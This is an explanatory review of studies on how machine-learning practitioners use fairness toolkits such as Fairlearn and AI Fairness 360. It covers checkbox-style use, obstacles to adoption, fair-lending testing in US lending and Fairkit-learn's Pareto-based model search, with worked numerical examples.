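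The participants said that they work this way on the job, which partly answers the question. Their statement is credible for copying code, because people know they do it and have little reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because a person who has never thought about proxies can't say whether they would have done so with more time.

More time would probably help with some of these behaviours more than others. Participants were bound to look uninformed in an hour-long session, because learning what dozens of metrics mean takes hours of reading. Asking whether another column might reveal a student's sex takes only a minute, but a practitioner with no reason to ask would still drop the sex column and move on, even with a week to spend. Participants switched from regression to classification because of what the toolkits supported, so they would do the same after a week, although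 a patient user might find the regression features that do exist.

The study may also have made participants more careful than usual, because they knew the session was about fairness and had the toolkits to remind them. At work, practitioners have to think of fairness unprompted, often while trying to meet an accuracy target. If people overlook proxies during an hour devoted to fairness, they may be even more likely to overlook them in their usual work.

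Neither argument establishes how often these errors occur in finished products. A colleague might catch a proxy in a review, and some companies have legal or fairness specialists who check models before launch. Researchers could test the objection more fairly by giving practitioners several weeks with a toolkit and their own data, then inspecting the resulting models for proxies. They could also compare newcomers with experienced users. If the errors come only from unfamiliarity, experienced users should make far fewer of them.

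## Does experience with a fairness toolkit change how practitioners handle harm?

Everyone in the think-aloud study by Deng and colleagues was new to fairness toolkits, so the study could not show whether experienced users would have worked differently. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed both newcomers and experienced users to find out whether toolkits make people reflect on the harm a model could do or just give them a box to tick.

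The study included 30 people who developed, deployed or evaluated machine-learning models. Twenty had used a toolkit, either Fairlearn (11 people) or AI Fairness 360 (nine), and the other ten had no practical experience of fairness work.

### The two tasks

All 30 participants began with the same task. A hospital wanted to know whether machine learning could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They received a notebook containing the data and described aloud how they would investigate. They did not have to write code, because the interviewers had prepared snippets for the most likely steps.

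The experienced users did only this task, with their own toolkit in the notebook, in an interview of about an hour. The newcomers did it without a toolkit. Five of them then received a tutorial on Fairlearn and five on AI Fairness 360, and each did a second task with that toolkit. In the second task, an insurer wanted to predict how heavily its customers would use medical services so that it could adjust its prices.

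Fairness metrics could reveal only some of the potential harms in both tasks. Balayn and colleagues list the potential harms in the paper's supplement, and the table gives a selection.

| Potential harm | Hospital task | Insurance task |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced data | 74% of patients Caucasian, 20% African American | 80% of customers white |
| Proxies for race | Region | Poverty status |
| Crude categories | Two genders, three age groups | Race recorded only as white or non-white |
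| Questionable purpose | A 30-day cut-off with no justification | Prices based on a person's predicted need for care |
| Risky data cleaning | Missing values more common for certain weights and medical specialities | Missing weights, mostly for women |

The last row shows how a routine step can cause harm before anyone calculates a metric. Suppose the insurer has records for 500 women and 500 men, and weight is missing for 190 women and 20 men. If a practitioner deletes the incomplete records, 310 women and 480 men remain, and the share of women falls from 50% to 39%. A toolkit would then compare the groups using only the remaining records, so its results would not show that anyone was missing.

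### What changed with the tutorial and with experience

In the first task, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. After the tutorial, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered ways to reduce a gap, though sometimes superficially. The experienced users said toolkits mainly saved them time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues who could not code.

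However, some participants took the toolkits "at face value", as Balayn and colleagues put it. They applied every metric without asking what it meant or whether it suited the task, and declared a model satisfactory once some metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values.

| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None before the tutorial | 10 | 6 |
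| Six months to a year | 9 | 4 |
| Two years or more | 11 | 2 |

(The paper calls the last two groups "relatively more experienced" and "very experienced". The years come from matching the group sizes to the supplement.)

The trend is consistent with people learning from experience, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would still occur about 8% of the time. Even among the most experienced people, two took the results at face value.

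### Computing every metric

Eleven participants said they would use all the available metrics. One reasoned that fairness matters in a hospital, so they would check every group metric in Fairlearn. This can be a sensible start, but practitioners run into difficulty when the metrics disagree and they have no basis for choosing between them. Four of the eleven gave reasons for prioritizing some metrics, such as the relative severity of different errors.

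The job-interview example from the first section shows how easily this happens. The model selected 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, and these figures yield at least five comparisons.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all people selected | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
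| Share of selected people who are qualified | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

If the practitioner accepts any ratio of at least 0.8, the model passes on three metrics and fails on two. Someone who picked one of the five at random would have a 60% chance of calling the model fair, even with no intention to mislead. A practitioner who wanted to launch the model could report only the last row, where it appears to work better for group B.

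Counting the passes would not settle the question either, because all three passing metrics depend on the label "qualified". Suppose managers had wrongly recorded 15 members of group B as unqualified, and the model rejected all of them. Group B would then have 40 qualified members, and the model would have selected only 20. The selection rate for qualified members of group B would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, and the ratio from 0.89 to 0.56. The other two metrics would still pass. To discover the mistake, a practitioner has to ask how the managers judged who was qualified, because running more metrics on the same labels would not reveal it.

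Some participants treated adding metrics as the solution. When the interviewers asked whether a single metric such as equal selection rates was enough, four said no but suggested adding another, such as one based on error rates. Another participant trusted a toolkit as long as it implemented the techniques correctly. Similarly, some data scientists trusted SHAP because it was popular.

### What divides careful and uncritical users

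How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. The researchers found no notable difference between users of Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 in how they thought about harm. But all ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the use case. Among those who had learned the metrics mainly from code, half looked at all of them without considering what they meant, as did 70% of the newcomers. (That is seven newcomers, one more than the face-value count, so the figures are approximate.)

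Ethics courses did not always help participants recognize harms. Four participants said such courses had introduced them to toolkits, but they did not mention any harms during the interview. A fifth, whose training had used case studies, identified several. Five people are too few to compare teaching methods, but the four show that someone can learn to run a toolkit without learning to recognize potential harms.

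Well-meant teaching could also narrow people's view of harm. Some participants had absorbed the advice to put data quality first and did not realize that a model's design can also cause unfairness. Three had learned about the energy cost of machine learning from a paper on large language models and thought only such models had this problem. The word "bias" also caused confusion, with one newcomer using it to mean the measurement noise of a particular blood-pressure machine.

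General experience with machine learning helped some participants who knew nothing about fairness metrics. Three participants who were new to fairness but had long careers in machine learning checked the model's performance on subgroups without being asked, while some less experienced participants who had received fairness training did not. Participants with a background in ethics, industrial design or sociology identified more relevant harms.

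Balayn and colleagues also point to personal circumstances, such as belonging to a disadvantaged group, and to employers, who decide whether staff have time and responsibility for this work. All six women in the study were critical of their own practices, while the men varied, but six women are too few to support a conclusion about gender. The researchers acknowledge that their interviews cannot establish which factors caused the differences.

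### The toolkit or the person who chose it?

The comparison between newcomers and experienced users cannot separate the effect of using a toolkit from differences in who chooses to use one. The researchers recruited partly through the toolkits' own Discord and Slack channels, which probably attract unusually committed users. Half of the 20 experienced users had done research on fairness, so they had much more to learn from than the toolkits. People who lose interest may also stop using toolkits within a year, which would make users with two or more years of experience look careful even if they had learned nothing from the toolkits.

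Comparing the newcomers before and after the tutorial avoids this problem, because the same ten people did both tasks. But all ten received the tutorial, so nobody knows how they would have handled the second task without it. They may have improved only because they had already practised on a similar health-care problem.

The tutorial also covered what fairness means, how its definitions differ and how mitigation works, so a lesson without any software might have had the same effect. People who have just taken a fairness tutorial can also guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Several newcomers said that talking with the interviewers did more than the toolkit to make them aware of harms. The researchers tried to limit the interviewers' influence by not asking directly about overlooked harms until after the second task, but they asked participants to explain their reasoning throughout.

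A randomized experiment could isolate the effect of the software by teaching two groups of newcomers the same lesson and giving only one group a toolkit. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other accepted the metrics without question, researchers would need about 23 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Harms outside the model's outputs

A perfectly even set of predictions can still serve a harmful purpose or rest on data that nobody should have collected. Balayn's (2023) doctoral thesis, *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, gives a fuller account of how participants dealt with such problems. It uses the same interviews and tasks, with 30 participants and 2,207 minutes of recording.

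Participants disagreed about whether the hospital and the insurer should be building these models at all. Some considered the effect on society. Others considered only the client, and one called the task appropriate because the business wanted to save money or staff time. In the insurance task, this reasoning leaves out the customers who might pay more because they are ill. Whether they should pay more is a question about the model's purpose, which can't be settled by equalizing error rates.

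Several participants questioned the columns in the data, but not all of them considered whether important information was missing, whether each column was meaningful, and whether its categories were suitable. For routine data tasks such as handling missing values and outliers, only one to three participants (3% to 10%) recognized that the task could cause or worsen harm. Only three discussed the working conditions of the crowd workers who label data.

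Some proposed remedies would have hidden a problem. Five participants suggested leaving under-represented populations out of the dataset and the model. This can bring a fairness metric closer to its target, because the metric no longer includes the people for whom the model works worst. If the hospital still used the model for those patients, the predictions could be even less accurate.

About 30% of participants wrongly believed that data representative of the real world would always produce a fair model. The job-interview labels are a counterexample because they would accurately represent the managers' past decisions, including the unfair ones.

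Nine participants assumed that fairness and accuracy always conflict. Wrong labels can make them seem to conflict when they don't, as in group B. If a new model also selected the 15 wrongly labelled people, measured accuracy for group B would fall from 0.85 to 0.70, because those selections would be counted as errors, but true accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.85. A practitioner who trusted the records would conclude that the fairer model was less accurate, when it was actually more accurate.

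Three of the 30 participants in Balayn's study proposed simply dropping a sensitive feature to make the model fair, compared with seven of 11 in the study by Deng and colleagues. Two thirds of Balayn's participants already had toolkit experience, which may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and methods.

The harms that participants "missed" come from a list the researchers drew from the academic literature, and Balayn does not claim that there is a single correct way to recognize or handle them. A participant might also have thought of a harm and not mentioned it. At work, they might have relied on a colleague or a hospital specialist to raise it, but they had neither in the interviews.

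Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, also report on 30 semi-structured interviews with developers of varying experience. They found no standard approach to harm, along with misconceptions, questionable practices and tensions between competing goals. The thesis chapter has the same main findings, number of interviews, type of sample and subject, so the interviews are very likely the same, although the abstract does not link the two. The 2023 paper, the thesis and the 2025 paper should therefore count as one sample of 30 people, not as independent confirmation of each other.

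### Do toolkits narrow the idea of ethics?

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) argues more broadly that AI ethics toolkits present ethics as technical work for individuals. It bases this criticism on the work the toolkits require of their users and how that work might go in a real company. It draws on professional vision, Charles Goodwin's term for the way members of a profession learn to see and understand events. In this view, toolkits help shape what practitioners see as an ethical problem.

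In the insurance task, for example, a practitioner who learned about fairness from a software library might look for different error rates between white and non-white customers. They can measure and reduce that gap on their own in a notebook. They might not think to question the plan to charge people according to their predicted need for care, and they could not change that plan without persuading the insurer's managers.

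*Seeing Like a Toolkit* cites a review of 77 AI ethics toolkits by Crockett and colleagues, who found that many lacked instructions or training to help people adopt them.

Some of the interview evidence fits this argument. Most participants, except a few with long experience in machine learning, did not plan to put much effort into contacting others with relevant knowledge or a stake in the outcome. Participants also said they could make harms visible, but that the client had the final say on whether to use a model. Among those with more fairness experience, 55% voiced concerns about toolkits, including that the tools could narrow critical thinking. One said fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

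The reply is that even a limited metric can reveal a disparity that nobody would otherwise measure. In the job-interview example, the model's decisions are correct for 165 of the 200 people, but this overall accuracy of 82.5% does not show that the model selects members of group B half as often as members of group A. A single line of toolkit code would show that disparity. The newcomers' behaviour gives this reply some support, because they had race and gender columns in the first task but rarely thought about fairness until the tutorial. One of them could imagine running a quick check and finding something they had not considered.

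A metric can also lead to a remedy outside the model. In an interview, one participant shared an anecdote about a system for allocating poverty benefits in Southern California. A simple comparison of rejection rates showed that the system rejected Hispanic applicants more often. The cause was the application form, which applicants who were not fluent in English found difficult to complete, and the solution was to offer the form in Spanish.

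Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the newcomers became more or less attentive to wider harms after the tutorial. The interviews therefore give no reason to think that practitioners would notice more of these harms without a toolkit. However, with ten people and a two-hour session, the researchers could easily have missed a gradual effect in either direction.

A metric is most useful when it shows a gap and someone looks for the cause, as in the benefits case. A favourable result gives people less reason to investigate. A practitioner who accepts it without checking may approve a model that rejects qualified people because their managers mislabelled them.

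## How far are the tools used at work, and what stands in the way?

Practitioners appear to use fairness and interpretability toolkits more than they did a few years ago. The broadest evidence is Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of 161 studies. In studies from before 2022, practitioners knew little about Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 or Google's What-If Tool, and many had never used or heard of such tools before taking part. In studies since 2023, practitioners audit their own products with these toolkits. Some also adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to the people who will read the explanations.

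The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer-science databases and several from other fields, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers that reported empirical research with people who work on AI in industry. Two of the nine reviewers annotated the papers and proposed themes, which the whole group then revised.

The increase in use is plausible, but the review cannot measure it. It does not estimate the share of practitioners who use a toolkit, and its before-and-after comparison of fairness toolkits relies on five studies from each period, which involved different kinds of people. The earlier five include the 2022 think-aloud study, whose eleven participants were all new to toolkits. The later five include interviews with fairness specialists, who would be expected to know them. Comparing newcomers with specialists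 would show an increase even if use had not changed.

Repeated interviews with the same people are better evidence. Vaast, whose work the reviewers describe, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But people can take ethics seriously without using a toolkit such as Fairlearn, so this change in attitudes doesn't show that the tools are used more.

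Because most of the studies used interviews and only two were controlled experiments, the review can show which obstacles practitioners name, but not how much more they would use the tools if an employer removed one. All nine reviewers had published studies that met their own criteria. This is hard to avoid in a small field and probably helped them find papers, but it means they were partly judging their own work. The evidence is also mostly Western, with participants from Asia in only nine papers. (The reviewers put the share of studies with US participants at about 80% in one place and 38% in another.)

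### How the research began

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of what commercial teams needed. It drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, and on a survey of 267 practitioners.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) summarizes how the problems researchers worked on differed from those practitioners worked on. Researchers had concentrated on metrics and on algorithms that remove bias from a model, while practitioners cared more about collecting suitable data and about auditing a system when they knew little about its users' demographics. A toolkit that bundles metrics and algorithms therefore mostly serves the researchers' priorities.

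In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations in deployed systems went mostly to machine-learning engineers, who used them for debugging, and seldom to the people the models' decisions affected.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people at 20 companies, in fields that included banking, health care and manufacturing. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers distinguished between people who build a model, people who try to break it, and people who use its results. Much of the interpretation happened when people in these different roles compared their ideas of what the model was doing. The researchers began with their own industry contacts and chose people with experience of interpretability, so the interviews show what such work involves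 but not how many companies do it.

### Too little knowledge, time and authority

More than 120 of the papers in the 2026 review report that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible-AI work, even when it was their job. A paper counts whether most of its participants lacked knowledge or only a few did, so the figure does not measure the share of practitioners who are untrained. The finding is consistent with the errors newcomers made when researchers watched them use toolkits.

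Boufaied and colleagues conducted 26 interviews with practitioners who had worked on projects across 23 countries. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. Others described unclear definitions of fairness and limited support for choosing metrics. Such confusion can start in a project's requirements, before anyone writes code. The researchers cite an example from earlier work, a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider applicants' finances, so a developer cannot tell what the requirement forbids. A requirement that approval rates for men and women with similar incomes differ by no more than five percentage points would be testable, although someone would still have to justify comparing people with similar incomes and allowing a five-point gap.

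Training would not help a practitioner who has no time to use it. More than 120 papers in the review also report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other development. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, fairness often came second to model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. In other studies, product teams set schedules and budgets that left practitioners time for only a superficial check. The problem is worse at start-ups, whose survival may depend on a quick launch.

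Studies since 2023 show that larger companies have begun to give engineers, designers and policy analysts dedicated responsible-AI roles. For some practitioners, good documentation is now a performance target. But people in these roles often can't stop a launch, and their teams are still small compared with the teams that build the models.

Practitioners respond to these limits by doing less than they think they should. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from academia and industry and found that competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support constrained evaluations. These constraints lead to satisficing, the term Kaur, Conrad and colleagues used to describe how data scientists stopped checking a model too early. Smith and colleagues use "pragmatic fairness" to describe the path from business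 constraints to a satisfactory but imperfect evaluation.

Superficial use of these tools can therefore have two causes. A data scientist who glances at a SHAP plot and moves on could have looked longer, and a better plot might help. A fairness specialist without access to the user database cannot do a fuller evaluation, however carefully they work, until a manager grants access.

Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), defends incremental progress on the grounds that nobody can fully achieve fairness. The argument is strongest when a partial evaluation finds a problem. Suppose a music service knows its artists' countries but not their gender. A comparison by country might show that the service rarely recommends artists from small countries, and the team could act on this. If the comparison found no gap, the team still wouldn't know whether the service treats female and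 male artists differently, but a manager who wanted to launch might treat the result as approval.

### Tools that do not fit the work

More than 100 papers in the 2026 review describe guidelines, processes or tools that are too general for the product or stage of development. Fairness toolkits mostly evaluate a finished model's predictions. They give less help with exploring data or designing features, although these steps come first and can introduce the bias that a metric later detects. Tools also need to suit the type of model. The practitioners who worked on recommender systems, for example, needed metrics for ranked lists.

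Researchers have described this problem more often than they have tried to solve it. Only 19 of the 161 papers propose a tool or process for a particular application, field or stage of development. A specialized tool also has fewer potential users, and so fewer people to maintain it.

Upkeep is already a problem for open-source fairness projects. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, searched GitHub for such projects and classified their maintenance:

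| Status | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Active | 32.2% |
| Inactive | 62.7% |
| Archived (read-only) | 5.1% |

The researchers also report that 53% of projects became inactive within three years. These figures are approximate. They sorted the fairness projects using a classifier trained on 1,003 repositories that others had labelled, so some labels may be wrong. They give the number of projects as 50 in one place and 61 or 62 in others, but the percentages fit a total of 59. They did not compare fairness tools with other research software, which may become inactive just as quickly.

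An inactive library can still calculate a selection rate correctly, but its old code may no longer run after a practitioner updates Python or scikit-learn, and nobody may answer when they report a fault. In one inactive project, issues took an average of 1,131 days, or about three years, to resolve.

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, the two best-known toolkits, are both active, which makes them safer choices in this respect. On average, active projects had about 14 more contributors than inactive ones. Industry projects were the most active, but Mim and colleagues also found specialized academic and individual projects with low but steady activity. A practitioner who needs a tool for health care or news recommendation may have to choose between a general library with many maintainers and a better-suited one that depends on one or two people.

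### Results that colleagues cannot read

Even when a tool fits the model, somebody else usually has to act on its results. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study worked in teams that had to communicate with product managers, customers and others. Across the studies in the 2026 review, technical staff often lacked training in presenting a fairness audit or a SHAP plot to designers, managers or compliance staff. People with backgrounds in law, ethics or design also struggled to turn a policy into instructions that engineers could follow.

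Part of translating a toolkit's results for managers is arithmetic. In the job-interview example, the model selected 90% of qualified people in group A and 80% in group B. The toolkit calculates an "equal-opportunity difference of 0.10", which a manager may not know how to interpret. The practitioner has to explain that for every 1,000 qualified people in group B, the model rejects 100 more than it would at group A's rate.

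Explanations that communicate well can still mislead. Hong and colleagues found that practitioners used interpretability work to build trust between people in the organization as well as trust in the model. An explanation can build that trust by persuading a manager, even if it describes the model inaccurately. A data scientist who has invented a plausible reason for a spike in a plot can pass it on to someone even less able to check it.

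### What predicts adoption

Practitioners' lists of obstacles do not show which ones affect use. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) studied this statistically in *From Expectation to Habit* by surveying 181 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. They used UTAUT2, a general model of technology adoption. In this model, people's beliefs about a tool affect their intention to use it, and intention, habit and organizational support affect how often they use it.

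Respondents rated several statements about each factor from 1 to 7. The researchers combined each factor's ratings into a score and estimated its relationship with intention or use while holding the other factors constant. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on expected performance scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on intention.

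| Factor | Intention to use a toolkit | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 0.47* | not estimated |
| Habit | 0.32* | 0.54* |
| Organizational support | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ease of use | 0.06 | not estimated |
| Influence of other people | 0.01 | not estimated |
| Enjoyment | −0.07 | not estimated |
| Intention | not applicable | 0.16* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The 0.54 for habit is probably a misprint for 0.453, because the test statistic and standard deviation beside it give a value of about 0.45. Either value would be the largest coefficient for use.

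Voria and colleagues conclude that expected performance and habit drive adoption. Their evidence does link expected performance to the intention to use a toolkit (a coefficient of 0.47), but intention had only a small relationship with actual use (0.16). The indirect effect of expected performance on use is therefore about 0.07 (0.47 × 0.16). The researchers call this relationship strong, but it is too small to justify that description. Convincing people that a toolkit works may make them intend to use it without making them much more likely to do so.

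Habit is a weaker explanation for toolkit use than its coefficient suggests. People who use a toolkit every week will tend to agree that using it has become automatic, so habit may be a result of use as much as a cause. Everyone answered the main questionnaire only once, so the survey can't separate cause from result. A company could test whether habit increases use by making a fairness check a routine step for randomly chosen teams and seeing whether they continued after the requirement ended.

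The small coefficient for ease of use may not contradict practitioners' complaints that toolkits are hard to learn, because the researchers gave priority to people who already knew the toolkits well. Anyone who had given up early was less likely to be included. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard deviation of 0.09 gives a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.23, so a modest effect is possible. Only 14% of respondents worked as data analysts, data engineers or data scientists, so the result may not hold for the people who would normally run a toolkit.

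*From Expectation to Habit*, by Voria and colleagues, found no detectable relationship between organizational support and either the intention to use fairness toolkits or their actual use. The 2026 reviewers, however, credit the paper with finding that fairness testing is habitual for some developers, especially where their organizations support it. The paper's survey asked whether employers required toolkits, but its model had no separate term for this, so the study doesn't show what happens when using them is compulsory.

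### Missing demographic data

Even a practitioner with the time and desire to use a toolkit needs to know which group each person belongs to. Many companies do not collect this information, sometimes for non-technical reasons. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about discrimination testing in US lending. One lawyer explained that testing without a legal mandate can increase a company's legal risk. A company may be worse off if it measures a gap and leaves it in place than if it never tests.

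US lenders generally have self-reported data on race only for mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. Most participants' firms estimated race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had described the method in a white paper, and lenders took this as a sign that they could use it. No comparable method exists for most other characteristics, such as disability.

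Wrong guesses can hide a gap. Suppose that a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, that the groups are the same size, and that the method assigns a share *q* of each group correctly. If its errors have nothing to do with who gets a loan, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(2q-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

| Share assigned correctly | Approval rate, people assigned to A | Approval rate, people assigned to B | Ratio |
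|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the lender would fail the test if it knew everyone's race but pass if it guessed race correctly for 70% of people. In practice, errors in these guesses probably depend on things that affect lending, such as where a person lives, so they could make a gap look larger or smaller.

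The estimates have also helped to keep the data missing by reducing the incentive to collect it. Black and colleagues found that lenders have a reason not to ask customers their race, even where the law lets them, because regulators accept estimates.

### What a legal duty changed in US lending

Lending is a useful contrast with the rest of industry because US law has prohibited discrimination in credit for about fifty years. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit in general. Lenders must avoid both disparate treatment, such as using race to decide on a loan, and disparate impact, where a practice produces unequal outcomes without a sufficient business reason.

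Enforcement of these laws is unusual because financial regulators can send examiners to a lender whether or not they suspect a problem, ask how it tests its models, and tell it to correct weaknesses. Under US employment law, by contrast, the federal agency mostly waits for someone to complain.

Every participant from a lender that these laws cover described a dedicated fair-lending unit, and nearly all believed that they had to test models for discrimination. The details varied, but many lenders followed similar steps:

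1. They rated each model's risk, with the closest scrutiny for models that directly affect consumers, such as those that approve or price loans.
2. They reviewed the input features, both by judgement and by measuring how closely each one correlated with a protected characteristic. Some lenders kept red, yellow and green lists of features.
3. They tested the riskiest models for disparate impact, for example with the ratio of approval rates.
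4. If they found a disparity, they searched for a "less discriminatory algorithm", meaning a model with similar performance and a smaller gap.

The second step covers the proxies that newcomers overlooked in the think-aloud study. Every review includes questions about proxies, so lenders do not rely on each data scientist to think of them.

Participants said they did this work because of regulators. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the team worried more about examinations than lawsuits. Fair-lending teams used news of settlements with other lenders to argue for higher standards at their own companies. A vendor who had seen no regular testing in insurance thought insurers would not test regularly unless required to.

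The interviews are good evidence that supervision led to routine testing. Engineers, lawyers and vendors gave much the same account, and they had little reason to understate their employers' goodwill. But the interviews don't compare similar companies with and without the duty, and banks also differ from other companies in their large compliance departments and long experience with statistical models.

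### What the duty did not change

Lenders had fair-lending teams because of the law, but executives still decided whether to follow their advice. At several lenders, executives could keep a model with a larger disparity if they accepted the legal risk. Fair-lending staff had to win support much as their counterparts in unregulated companies did, sometimes by asking people whether they would want their grandmother to know what they were doing.

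Much of the conflict was over how much performance a lender should give up for a fairer model. Some modellers would give up none. One vendor described modellers whose model scored 0.50 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. They rejected alternatives that scored 0.49 and 0.48, which are 2% and 4% lower. The same vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. It is hard to see why a loss of that size is acceptable as a model ages but not as a way to reduce a disparity.

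Most participants described a crude way of searching for a fairer model, called "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one feature, retrains the model, checks the gap, and repeats this for each feature. This method fails when two features carry the same information. If a customer's postcode and local branch both reveal race, a model that loses one can rely on the other, so each test shows little improvement even though removing both might have helped. A few lenders searched much more widely, training up to thousands of models with different designs and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

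Many lenders thought the law discouraged better methods, because they interpreted the ban on disparate treatment to mean that nobody should use demographic data while building a model. That interpretation rules out many of the remedies in fairness toolkits, including Fairlearn's reductions and adversarial debiasing, which both require data on people's groups during training. Black and colleagues disagree with it, but a cautious legal department may still prefer an ineffective method that regulators have accepted to a better one that they have not approved.

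For the same reason, many lenders separated the people who built models from the people who tested them. According to one engineer, developers could learn that a model had failed and had to be changed, but could not see the analysis showing what was wrong. One lender gave its developers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out the demographic information it was meant to conceal. Several participants found the separation deeply frustrating, and at least one left a job partly because of it.

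Regulators did not specify which metric to use or how large a gap was acceptable. Some lenders used this freedom to try new methods, and others did as little as they could. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it expected it could justify those models as common practice. Another lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions did not widen the historical differences in default rates between groups. This check cannot detect unfairness already reflected in the historical rates, for instance if one group defaulted more often because lenders had charged it higher interest.

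Tests also focused on race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics, because lenders believed those two were enough to satisfy regulators. An engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of the search for a fairer model. This resembles the checkbox behaviour that Balayn and colleagues saw among toolkit users, except that here the practitioners knew what a serious search would involve.

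Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before a major change in enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would no longer assess bias on statistical evidence alone, and later removed liability for disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The statute has not changed, and courts have consistently interpreted it as prohibiting disparate impact. The interviews do not cover how large lenders responded, and they did not include smaller institutions or state regulators. If participants were right that they tested mainly because examiners would check, lenders should now test less. If lenders keep testing as much as before, habit or the remaining risk of lawsuits must matter more than participants thought.

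## Which changes to the tools have been shown to help?

A redesigned tool might prevent some of the errors people make with the current ones, such as accepting a spike at age 38 or overlooking a proxy, though it cannot give a practitioner the authority to stop a launch. Researchers have proposed many redesigns and tested a few of them by measuring whether users did better work. Others are supported only by favourable user ratings or by an argument that they should help.

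### Usability and effectiveness

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, explain why favourable ratings are not enough. Usability is how easily the intended users can operate a tool, while effectiveness is how far using it causes the intended result. If a practitioner calculates a disparate-impact ratio of 0.50 in two minutes and launches the model unchanged, the toolkit was usable but not effective.

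The researchers found 243 responsible-AI tools, which include documentation templates and workshop guides as well as software. They excluded 98 that were unavailable or did not fit their definition. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety, including ten software toolkits, and read 37 publications about those 27 tools. Most of the evaluations tested usability, usually with small groups.

Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of these studied what they called the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide, and a third claimed that another workshop guide had a societal impact. Three other publications used the developers' own experience with their tool as evidence.

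Berman and colleagues selected the tools for variety and searched in late 2022, so four in 37 is not an estimate for all tools or for newer ones. But it is consistent with the shortage of controlled experiments in the 2026 review of industry practitioners.

A laboratory experiment can show that a tool has efficacy, which Berman and colleagues place between usability and effectiveness. A tool has efficacy if it produces the intended result under favourable conditions, for example when a participant has a clean dataset and a clear task and does not have to persuade a manager. The best-tested fairness redesign has evidence of efficacy.

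### How Fairkit-learn searches for a compromise

*Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2020) describes Fairkit-learn, an open-source toolkit that builds on AI Fairness 360 and scikit-learn and compares models on accuracy and fairness together. With those two libraries alone, users have to write the code for this comparison themselves.

The user lists some training algorithms, the settings to try for each, the cut-offs for a favourable decision, any mitigation algorithms and the metrics that matter. The software then trains a model for every combination. For example, two algorithms with four settings each, three cut-offs and an optional mitigation step give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 models.

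Most of these are not worth considering, because another model is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Write *a* for a model's accuracy and *r* for its disparate-impact ratio, where a ratio closer to 1 is better and no ratio in this example exceeds 1. Model *M* makes model *M*′ redundant if

$$a(M)\ge a(M')\quad\text{and}\quad r(M)\ge r(M')$$

and at least one of the two is strictly greater. The models that no other model makes redundant form the Pareto-optimal set. Five invented models show how the rule works.

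| Model | Accuracy | Disparate-impact ratio | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.65 | No, model 2 is better on both |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.85 | No, model 4 is as fair and more accurate |

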